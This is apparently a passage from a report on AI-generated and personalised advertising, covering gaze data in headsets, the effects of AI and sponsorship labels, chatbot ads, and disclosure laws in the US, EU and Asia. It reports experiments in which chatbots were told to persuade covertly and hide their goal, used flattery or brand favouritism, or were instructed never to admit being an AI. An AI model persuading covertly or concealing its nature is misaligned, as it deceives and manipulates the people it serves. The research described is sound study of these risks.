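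Meta gives apps more data. If a user agrees, an app receives real-time "abstracted gaze data", which software calculates from the eye images, but Meta does not share the images. Outside developers handle the data under their own privacy policies and may use it only for purposes that Meta's developer rules permit. However, Meta says in its notice on hand and body tracking that it does not control how other companies' apps use hand and body tracking data.

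Meta lets developers use some account data to promote their own apps, but not what it calls "Device User Data". Developers may use the Advertising ID only for advertising. For its work headsets, Meta says it processes gaze data on the device or on its own servers, to sharpen the picture where the user is looking or to let them interact with virtual objects.

Google relies mainly on permissions. Under Google's *Understand permissions for XR*, apps must ask users before tracking their faces or eyes, with separate permissions for approximate and precise gaze. According to Android Central's *Android XR headsets will take a vital camera option from Android phones*, apps don't receive the camera's view of the user's face, but they can receive an avatar that reproduces eye and face movements in real time. Google also has permissions for hand and head tracking. However, some apps that take over the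 whole view can track the head without asking, and head movement was one of the two signals that identified the *Beat Saber* players.

Fellside's own app therefore couldn't read Ruth's gaze on a Vision Pro, but on a Meta or Google headset with eye tracking it could ask her for access. She might agree so that she could select shoes by looking at them, and the same data would show which pair she kept looking back at.

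## What labels and disclosures change

Instagram could tell Ruth that AI made her shoe ad, that Fellside paid for it, or that software chose it for her. Experiments suggest that people believe AI labels, but that a labelled message usually changes their minds as much as an unlabelled one. Labels reduced clicks in two field experiments. Disclosing a chatbot's instructions to persuade people had a much larger effect on persuasion. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) showed people these instructions in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, the chatbot's average effect on their opinions fell from about 13 points to 6.

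### Three messages and the questions they answer

| Label | What Ruth can learn from it | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | The scene may not have happened, and Joan may not exist | Whether the claims about the shoe are true |
| "Sponsored" | Someone paid for the ad | Whether Joan is real |
| "Chosen for you" | Data about Ruth affected which ad she saw | Whether software composed Joan's face or words for her |

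The AI label addresses the first two authenticity questions, whether the scene happened and whether the speaker is real. But *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that a source label only puts an item in a category and gives no evidence about the item itself. If Fellside's video of a runner crossing a stream had an AI label, Ruth should stop treating the dry sock as proof that the shoe is waterproof, though it still might be.

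Sponsorship labels address the third question, who pays and whether the speaker means it, but not the others. *Sponsorship disclosure in virtual influencer marketing* analysed 48,147 comments on virtual influencers' posts and found that users were confused about the characters' identity whether or not a post disclosed a sponsor.

Targeting labels only partly show whether someone composed the message for the viewer, which is the fourth question. A notice that software selected an ad for Ruth would be true whether it was a stock ad or one written for her alone. The AI labels used by Meta, TikTok and YouTube don't provide the missing information, because they indicate how content was made, not whom it was made for.

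### How a label reaches the screen

*AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) divides the disclosure process into four steps: creation, declaration, detection and display. Different parties carry them out, and each step can fail.

Many AI generators, but not all, add a machine-readable mark to what they produce. Examples include Google's SynthID, which is an invisible watermark, and C2PA metadata, which records how the file was made. People can remove these marks. Taking a screenshot, for example, creates a new file without the original's metadata.

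**Declaration** means that the advertiser states whether an ad contains AI material. Google introduced a setting for this across its advertising products in July 2026, but warns in *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* that using it doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. Advertisers may have a commercial reason not to declare AI material, or may not know it is there. Meta's tool made a distorted bicycle picture without REI's knowledge, so REI could not have declared it.

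**Detection.** The platform looks for marks and may also run a classifier, software that estimates whether content is AI-made. Google automatically flags material from its own generative ad tools. Detection can also flag the wrong content. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label, which appeared on genuine photographs that people had retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

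AI labels on ads may be placed where few people look. According to ContentGrip's *Meta adds AI ad labels as synthetic creative becomes routine*, Google puts its "How this ad was made" panel in a menu, and Meta puts its AI notice in the ad information menu. The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. "AI info" could describe an invented woman or a retouched photograph of a real one. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes research in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" or "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

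New York and the EU now require AI labels on some ads. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade body, has voluntary rules that call for a label when AI could mislead a reasonable consumer. *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (Rijo, 2026) gives several of the IAB's examples. Ads that should be labelled include those with a photorealistic AI influencer, or with pictures of furniture that a shop generated without photographing the product or the room. A label isn't needed for an animated gecko, or for a real photograph of a supplement placed in front of an AI-generated gym.

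These rules would require a label for Joan's face, but generally not for the lines an LLM wrote for her. Text is the cheapest part of an ad to tailor, so much personalisation would go unlabelled even if every advertiser complied.

### An audit of ads on Facebook and Instagram

In October 2026 Resemble AI, which sells software for detecting synthetic media, published an audit of 37,768 image and video files from ads in Meta's public archive. Its software flagged 3,379 of them (8.9%) as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of the flagged files had any mention of AI in the ad's text (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). Resemble judged that 70% of the fakes it categorised were meant to pass as real photographs or footage, and 46% showed a person.

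Resemble has a commercial interest in finding undisclosed AI, and its detector can make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 3% of genuine files, about 1,050 of the 3,379 flagged files would be genuine. It would also have missed some fakes, because the main scan did not cover sound. In a separate set of betting and cryptocurrency ads, 62 of the 142 fakes were caught only by their audio. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 8.9%, but disclosure in the text was almost absent either way. Even if a third of the flagged files were genuine, two mentions would be less than 0.1% of the rest.

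However, the audit would not have counted a disclosure outside the ad's text, such as a notice in Meta's ad information menu. It also cannot show how many advertisers broke the law, because Resemble could not establish where most of the ads had run. Resemble had collected the ads by searching for the names of 509 companies, which also brought up ads from retailers, affiliates and scam pages.

Resemble also checked 971 files for provenance metadata, such as C2PA records, and found none. Either nobody had added it or it had disappeared before the files reached the archive. Either way, a platform that relied on metadata alone would have had nothing to detect.

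### Effects on clicks and ratings

The 31.5% in the title of Rijo's article on the IAB comes from a study by researchers at New York University (NYU) and Emory University, which the IAB cites as a reason not to label everything. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that ads created entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts, but telling consumers about the AI reduced clicks by 31.5%. The field test ran on Google's Display Network, and the comparison was with unlabelled human-made ads, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

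The measured effect of a label depends on which ad the labelled one is compared with. Suppose a human-made ad gets 100 clicks, an unlabelled AI ad 119 and a labelled AI ad 68.5. The labelled ad gets 31.5% fewer clicks than the human-made ad, but about 42% fewer than the unlabelled AI ad. This is only an illustration, since 19% was the largest gain and some of the labelled ads were apparently human designs that AI had edited. Google's delivery software may also have shown the labelled and unlabelled ads to different people.

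The NYU and Emory researchers also found that people rated identical images lower when they knew AI had made them. This could help explain the 21.2-point penalty for ads that people recognised as AI-made.

*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers that varied how human a virtual influencer looked and whether viewers were told it was AI. More human-looking influencers got more engagement. Disclosure reduced link clicks and three-second video plays, especially for the most realistic characters. A follow-up online experiment suggested that this was because people had expected a human and felt negatively when they learned otherwise.

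The paper reports that the negative effects reversed among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before. This claim rests on a comparison within that group, where disclosed influencers did better when they were highly realistic than when they were less so. That comparison doesn't show that disclosure itself increased engagement, which would require comparing the same realistic influencer with and without a label.

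The prominence of a disclosure also matters. *Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025), a University of Amsterdam study, reports two experiments with 245 and 429 American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. The women saw either a human influencer or a virtual influencer with a prominent or subtle disclosure. They found the prominently disclosed influencer less credible than the other two, and lower credibility went with worse attitudes to the brand and less intention to buy. The results suggest that subtle labels do less damage to advertising, although an advertiser could get the same benefit from a label that nobody reads.

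Explaining AI's role in more detail might soften the reaction. *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an ad for a fictional backpack. Some of the 326 participants learned only that generative AI had created the whole ad. Others also read that it had analysed market reports, written the text and made the images. On a seven-point scale, the average attitude to the ad was 4.37 with the brief disclosure and 4.74 with the detailed one, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). In a second experiment with 269 people, the averages were 4.33 with no disclosure, 4.34 with a vague one and 4.44 with a clear one, again without a significant difference.

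Le and colleagues nevertheless conclude that clear explanations improve attitudes by making the way the ad was produced seem more credible. They base this on the finding that participants who rated the explanation as clear also tended to trust the process and like the ad, but people who like an ad may rate it highly on everything. Comparing the randomly assigned groups shows no reliable gain from a clearer explanation. It also shows no sign that the vague AI label lowered ratings, although with about 90 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of half a point.

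An industry test had similar results. The research company MediaScience tried four kinds of AI label on video ads with 900 Americans and found no significant decline in brand choice, memory or liking, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn't the problem for most consumers*.

These results may conflict with the field tests less than they seem to. If 65 people in 10,000 click on an ad, a 31.5% fall means about 20 fewer clicks. That loss is expensive for an advertiser, but it requires only 0.2% of viewers to behave differently, and a survey of 900 people would almost certainly be too small to detect it.

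### Effects on persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

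The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. This effect differed by only 0.11 points between the AI label and no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older participants, however, reacted less favourably to the AI label than to the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views, and their label described the AI as an expert, which may have made it seem more credible. Their messages also relied on evidence and expert opinion. An AI label might weaken a personal story like Joan's more, because it matters there that someone lived through the events. However, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which disclosing AI authorship made little difference when the message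 matched the reader's personality.

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure in live conversations between 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw the EU's "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same label, but their card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

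| Disclosure | Average change in support (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label probably failed because it gave participants no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did give new information, and people who read them were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, argued back more in their own minds and felt colder towards the chatbot. The persuasion knowledge model predicts these reactions when people recognise a tactic.

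The experiment can't show which part of the instructions mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its goal is alarming, and a plain notice that it is designed to persuade might have less effect. Participants also had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, but outside an experiment, some people would read the card and leave. Others would get used to such cards and stop reading them. A company that writes its own disclosure can also leave out unflattering details.

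Knowing about targeting seems to offer less protection. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that political ads tailored to viewers' personalities kept their advantage even when viewers were warned about the tailoring. The reason for the targeting may matter more than the fact of it. The Intercept describes research at Harvard Business School in which people saw identical ads with different explanations of why they had received them. Ads did worse when the explanation revealed practices people found unacceptable, such as using data from other websites. People who learned that a chatbot was secretly reading their heart rate and pupils rated it as less persuasive, but learning this had no detectable effect on how far their opinions moved.

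### Ads inside chatbot answers

An ad on Instagram has a border around it, but when a chatbot recommends a sponsor's product in the middle of an answer, only a label added by the company sets the ad apart. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred users' interests from their conversations and worked suitable products into its replies. They divided 179 people between a version without ads, one with unlabelled ads and one with disclosed ads.

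About 49% of participants did not notice any ads even with the disclosure. Many noticed products in the answers without thinking of them as advertising. Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when they saw the disclosure. Few clicked on the disclosure to find out more. Several asked the chatbot about its ads instead, which suggests that a company could explain them in the conversation, provided the chatbot answers honestly.

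In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the titles were "sponsored", so choosing at random would give a sponsored book 20% of the time. The detection score is the percentage of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across people, with those who noticed no bias counted as zero.

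| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Placed high in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Placed first by a chatbot, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels almost doubled detection but reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may have had a modest effect that the experiment missed. Detection was 35%, which is strangely low given that the labels were on the screen. The researchers suggest that participants may not have connected a book's sponsorship with bias in the chatbot. If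 so, they could have read "Sponsored" and still taken the recommendation as sincere advice.

Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that used a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen labels all along.

OpenAI keeps its ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. In the book experiment, placement alone had little effect. The effect was large when the chatbot argued for the product, and a label did not reliably undo it.

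### Warnings during the conversation

Unlike a label, which appears before or beside a message, a warning can appear at the moment someone is being pressured. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that monitors a chatbot and uses an animated dog to alert the user when it detects tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. A separate AI model does the monitoring, so the user doesn't have to rely on the chatbot to report on itself.

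One study tested a tool that warns people when a chatbot is trying to manipulate them. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics. They followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the tool and 53.7% with warnings at the moment of manipulation. Teaching people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly help, and neither did making them write a response to each warning.

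The warnings changed what people did without making them better at spotting manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and those who got warnings flagged no more than the others. Each group had only about 30 people, so the result needs repeating. The compliance figure covers only manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may have made people more cautious about good advice too.

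*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a prototype that gives more detail. It highlights the words that use a tactic, names the tactic, and describes a possible hidden incentive behind it. In Joan's case, such a tool might indicate that a story about getting home safely plays on a fear of injury, and that Fellside earns money if Ruth buys the shoe. The incentive would be only a guess unless the company had to disclose it.

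### Labels and accurate judgement

When a label lowers an ad's click rate, people may be avoiding honest AI-made ads along with misleading ones, so the lower rate doesn't mean they are judging ads more accurately. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that readers in a representative British sample thought an article less accurate when it had an AI label. Other researchers have found that such labels reduce trust even in true news headlines, because readers assume AI wrote the entire text. If Ruth distrusts the accurate caption about 30-day returns because the picture above it is labelled as AI-made, the label has made her judgement worse.

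Labels can also change how people see everything else. When only some disputed stories carry a warning, the stories without one gain credibility, which researchers call the implied truth effect. It persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works. This research concerned warnings about disputed content, and AI labels on ads may not have the same effect, but the logic carries over. If a share $p$ of ads is AI-made and labels reach a share $d$ of those, the probability that an unlabelled ad is AI-made is

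$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

If 9% of ads are AI-made, as in the Resemble audit, and half of those are labelled, the probability that an unlabelled ad is AI-made is 4.7%. If 90% are labelled, it falls to 1%, so Ruth would be right to trust unlabelled ads somewhat more in a well-labelled feed. But if hardly any are labelled, the probability stays at about 9%, and she learns almost nothing from a missing label. The unlabelled fakes are also likely to include the worst ones, because fraudsters have the least reason to label their ads.

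The effect of a label also depends on whether people think they are seeing a mix of human and AI content. In an experiment with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by humans, telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed the profiles were a mix of the two. Social media feeds are also mixed, which may be one reason why labels reduced clicks in the field but did not make a policy message less persuasive in a survey where people saw only one.

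Most of these experiments can't show whether labels help people tell real content from fake, because each used only human-made or only AI-made items. A better test would mix real and generated ads, label some of them wrongly, and measure whether people's beliefs followed the labels or the ads.

The study by Gallegos and colleagues comes closest, because some of its labels were false. AI had written the message, but only 31% of the people who saw no label thought so, compared with 94.6% of those who saw a correct AI label. So a correct label can make people's beliefs about a message's origin much more accurate, even when it doesn't change how much the message persuades them. But 89.3% of those who were falsely told that a human expert had written the message believed that too. If an advertiser labelled Joan "a real customer", people would probably believe it about as often.

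## Laws that require synthetic ads and avatars to be identified

Since 9 June 2026, New York has required sellers to disclose an invented presenter such as Joan, and California will do so from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a business that uses AI to make such a presenter has had to label her since 2 August 2026. None of these laws requires a label on the words an LLM wrote for Joan, or a notice that software matched her age to Ruth's. The New York and California laws are not aimed at viewers in Ohio, where Ruth lives, so she may see a label only if Fellside runs the labelled version of the ad nationwide.

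| | New York | California | EU deepfake rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A digital figure meant to pass as a human performer, but not as an identifiable one | A realistic AI-made figure or voice that is prominent in the ad and is no identifiable person | AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, things or events and falsely seem authentic |
| Who must disclose | The seller that produces the ad, if it knows | Whoever creates the ad and has it published | The business that decides how to use the AI |
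| Notice | Conspicuous, in any wording | Hard to miss, in wording close to the law's examples | Clear at first exposure, without special tools |
| Main exemptions | Audio ads, translation, ads for films and games | Translation, accessibility features, ads for films and games | Private use and law enforcement, with a lighter duty for evidently artistic works |
| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 per violation, and possible prosecution | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
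| Start | 9 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

### New York and California

*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) amended section 396-b of New York's general business law to require ads to identify synthetic figures. The requirement covers figures made with generative AI or any other "software algorithm", so it could apply to a photorealistic character modelled by 3D artists. California's law covers only generative AI.

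New York requires a seller to disclose a synthetic performer only if the seller has "actual knowledge" that the ad contains one. A company that buys a finished video without asking how the agency made it may have no such knowledge, so the rule gives companies a reason not to ask. The law does not hold newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services or billboard owners liable for the ads they carry.

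New York's fines are small per violation, but Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out that the law does not define a single violation. It could be one ad, one placement or one day. This matters most for personalised campaigns. If Fellside ran 150 versions with different undisclosed presenters, the penalty would be $746,000 if each version counted separately, but $1,000 if the whole campaign counted once. The law also does not specify who enforces it, though the firm expects the state's Attorney General to do so. Consumers have no express right to sue under it, according to the National Law Review, but they may try to use New York's general law on deceptive practices.

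California's governor signed a law on synthetic performers in ads on 16 September 2026. It applies when a synthetic performer appears "prominently", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026). That includes demonstrating the product in the foreground, delivering the sales message, or illustrating or reacting to it. A generated customer who smiles while a narrator praises a shoe would count, but a generated face in a distant crowd probably would not. The disclosure has to resemble "this performance features a synthetic performer" or "no human performer is depicted". Platforms and broadcasters have to remove an ad only after being served with a court order against it.

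A breach counts as false advertising. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and an injured person can sue for an injunction and the return of money or property. A breach is also a misdemeanour, punishable by up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026).

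The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored the bill, and the bill's author said that undisclosed synthetic performers deceived consumers and threatened entertainment workers. This helps explain why the law applies when an ad shows an artificial performer, whether or not the message is misleading or tailored.

Technology companies objected to that trigger. In August 2026, TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2026), written for a coalition of industry groups, argued that the bill would put warnings on ads that deceive no one. The coalition asked the legislature to cover only uses likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about a material claim, exempt audio ads, end private lawsuits, and give advertisers 30 days to correct an ad. The final law includes none of these changes.

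The IAB's voluntary framework, which bases labelling on whether AI could mislead a reasonable consumer, is closer to what the coalition wanted. This avoids pointless labels, but it leaves each advertiser to judge whether its own ad is misleading. California's rule is easier for outsiders to check, though Joan would need a label under both.

Neither state's synthetic-performer law covers a deepfake of a recognisable person, such as the dental ad that copied Tom Hanks. California deals with such deepfakes partly through its right of publicity, which limits the commercial use of someone's likeness. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a new law, SB 1111, extends that right to realistic digital copies of a person's face or voice. A separate bill would have required a disclaimer in health ads with AI-generated medical professionals, but it stalled at an August committee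 hearing, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026).

California's AI Transparency Act also requires the makers of AI generators to put a hidden mark in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that detects it. A 2026 amendment removed an exemption for services with fewer than a million monthly users. From January 2027, large platforms will have to detect such origin data or make it available. Another new California law, AB 1609, requires businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot.

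### The EU's four duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, which use them professionally. It imposes four duties:

1. Providers must design chatbots and avatars so that people know they are dealing with an AI.
2. Providers of generators must add machine-readable marks to the output and make it possible to detect them.
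3. Deployers must tell people when a system infers their emotions or sorts them into categories from bodily data.
4. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market had until 2 December to add marks. That extension, now over, came from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that became law in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. Deployers don't have to label deepfakes generated before 2 August, so a Joan video made in July could apparently keep running without a label.

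The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing persons", which seems to exclude an invented person like Joan. The Commission includes people who could plausibly exist, because invented people can deceive viewers too. This reading fits the law's purpose better than its wording, and an advertiser could challenge it in court.

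Under the guidelines, an AI-generated image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. An ad that shows a real car in front of a generated landscape doesn't count, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car, and a video of mice arguing about cheese doesn't count because nobody would think it was real.

Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) reports that advertising cannot use this lighter rule, but the guidelines accept that some ads may be evidently creative or fictional. They exclude a realistic synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product in a video that only shows what the product does. Joan's testimonial is close to that example, so Fellside will probably need a full label.

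The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to comply, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted as adequate. According to PPC Land, the label has to be part of the content itself, with nothing covering it. Companies can use a free EU icon that reads "AI GENERATED", "AI MODIFIED" or just "AI". In user tests, people noticed and understood icons with a word such as "modified" better than the icon alone.

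The code also calls for generators to add two hidden marks to most content: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Unlike the metadata, the watermark may survive a screenshot. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* warns that if someone strips the marks and spreads an unlabelled deepfake, it could be hard to decide who is liable.

### Avatars that talk to customers

If Joan becomes an embodied agent that answers questions, the first duty applies as well. The duty has an exception for speakers that are obviously AI, but the Commission limits this to cases with "almost no doubt". Realistic avatars in virtual or augmented reality do not qualify when users may find it hard to tell them from people. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a watermark that only software can read is enough to meet the duty.

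One clear notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or long conversations in immersive environments where people may become distressed. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is. Lim and colleagues instructed their virtual health coach never to say that it was an AI. That instruction would break this rule in a commercial product, but the Act exempts systems used only for research.

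Under the guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as purchases must also disclose whom they act for. An agent that sold shoes for Fellside would therefore have to name the company. It would not have to reveal its instructions, though disclosing a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

If the agent inferred Ruth's emotions from headset data, Fellside would also have to tell her about that under the third duty. The guidelines give the example of a pop-up before a computer game that records the player's face to capture emotions. (Other laws determine whether such profiling is allowed at all.)

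Fines for breaking any of these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. If Fellside had a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €600,000. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority.

### China, India and South Korea

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require services that generate text, sound, images, video or virtual scenes to add a notice that people can see or hear, and another in the file's metadata. A service can leave out the visible or audible notice if the user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labelling the file. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and platforms must check the metadata and label content that appears to be synthetic. The measures set no fines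 of their own and rely on penalties in other laws.

India's amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require platforms and AI tools to add prominent labels and embedded metadata to realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not to routine edits. Large social networks must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. A platform that knowingly allows breaches risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

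South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to tell users about it in advance and to label its output. Output that could pass for real must carry an especially clear notice. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, though the government promised at least a year without fines. Because the Act doesn't bind advertisers that only use such tools, the government announced plans in December 2025 for a separate duty to label AI-made ads.

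### What can go unlabelled

If Fellside removed Joan and put a line written for Ruth over a photograph of the shoe, the state laws would not apply, because there would be no performer. The EU generally doesn't require a label on advertising text unless it makes claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Even then, the text needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

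The EU rule also covers only text that a company publishes to a fairly large number of people. A sentence generated for Ruth alone may not count as published, so the duty to label text is less likely to apply the more finely the text is tailored. The code of practice doesn't help much, because it exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) from watermarking, and most ad copy is shorter than that.

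New York exempts audio ads, while California and the EU cover synthetic voices. The coalition behind TechNet's letter argued that a spoken notice uses up expensive airtime and that concern about synthetic performers is weakest in audio. The first point is reasonable, since even the shorter of California's two wordings takes about two seconds to say, and many radio ads last only 15 or 30 seconds. The coalition gave no evidence for the second point. Listeners also can't check for visual flaws, and people often mistake cloned voices for real ones.

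These laws are harder to apply when advertisers don't know what is in their ads. A tool like the one that altered REI's bicycle picture could one day invent a presenter. New York's law would excuse a seller who did not know. California's new duty has no such condition, but it applies to whoever "creates" the ad and has it published. A court would have to decide who that is when a platform's software makes Joan. California's older false-advertising law also depends on what an advertiser knew or should have known, so ignorance may still matter in that state.

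In the EU, responsibility for labelling a synthetic ad falls on whoever decides to use AI, known as the deployer. If Fellside leaves that decision to an agency, the agency is the deployer and has to label the ad. A platform that only displays other companies' ads is not a deployer, though it arguably would be if it chose to generate new versions itself.

PPC Land reports that Google introduced a setting for declaring AI content on 9 July 2026. The setting covers five advertising products, but website owners who show ads through AdSense have no equivalent. PPC Land describes the change as moving liability towards advertisers. Under the EU guidelines, an advertiser can rely on a platform's labelling tool if the resulting notice is clear, but a notice hidden under layers of menus does not count as clear. Google and Meta have both put AI information in ad menus, so an advertiser who declares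 a deepfake correctly may still fail to give European viewers adequate notice.

In augmented reality, the main difficulty is where to put the label. The Commission treats virtual and augmented reality as video under the rule on hidden marks, though the rule doesn't cover ordinary computer rendering. If Ruth's glasses showed her three realistic runners in Harrows, the deepfake rule would seem to require a clear notice when she first saw them, but there would be no frame around the runners to hold the notice. Under China's measures, the notice goes on the opening screen of a virtual scene, and Ruth may have forgotten it by the time the runners pass her.

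### Making virtual ads look virtual

Rosenberg proposes requiring virtual ads to look different from real things. The runners might have a coloured outline, for example, or a tint that no real person has. The mark would stay on the runners as they moved, so Ruth would not have to match a notice in the corner of her view to one person on a busy path.

The outline could be easy to add, because the glasses' software draws every virtual object and could include it automatically. The bigger drawback for advertisers would be that an outlined runner stands out from the scene, when some of the VR users whom Mhaidli and colleagues interviewed wanted ads to blend in. Small companies may worry less about the outline than about lawsuits, which were also the coalition's main concern about private enforcement in California.

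People may also stop noticing the mark. Opponents of the California bill argued that consumers would learn to ignore labels if there were too many, and the Commission's guidelines warn of the same problem, which they call "banner blindness". In augmented reality, an outline drawn only around ads would help Ruth recognise them, but she would soon learn to ignore it if her glasses also outlined every map arrow and message.

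Recognising that something is virtual doesn't always remove its influence either. A distinct look might have helped the people Wang and colleagues fooled with copied blocks, but not those who knew the shirt logos were virtual and were still swayed by them.

In the United States, the proposal would also face a First Amendment objection, because the amendment limits the government's power to make advertisers say things. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* generally allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that prevents confusion or deception. The legislature wrote SB 1050 with this test in mind and declared in the law that its label is purely factual.

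The legislative committee thought California probably had a substantial interest in requiring the label, because synthetic performers can look flawless in a way no real person does and because shoppers may want to know whether a company hires human actors. A court may be less sympathetic than a committee considering a bill. The second reason is also weaker under *Zauderer*, because preferring companies that hire actors is different from being deceived about a product.

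Rosenberg's rule would probably be harder to defend in court than a label. A label such as "No human performer is depicted" only adds a fact to an ad, whereas a compulsory outline changes how the advertiser's own images look. A court could treat that as a restriction on expression, and the state would then have to show that it had a substantial interest and had designed the rule carefully to serve it. Requiring a short "ad" tag beside each virtual object would be closer to the disclosures courts already allow, but Ruth could miss the tag more easily.

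## Laws on targeting, manipulation and personal data

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans tailoring an ordinary shoe ad to an adult such as Ruth. The EU does ban manipulative AI, but only where significant harm is likely, and a $130 pair of shoes with 30-day returns falls far short of that. Fellside's larger legal problem is Joan's story. If viewers take her for a real customer, the ad probably breaks EU and US rules against false testimonials, even if everyone sees the same version.

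### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the penalties since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the causal link between technique, distortion and harm as a separate condition. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices explain how it interprets each condition.

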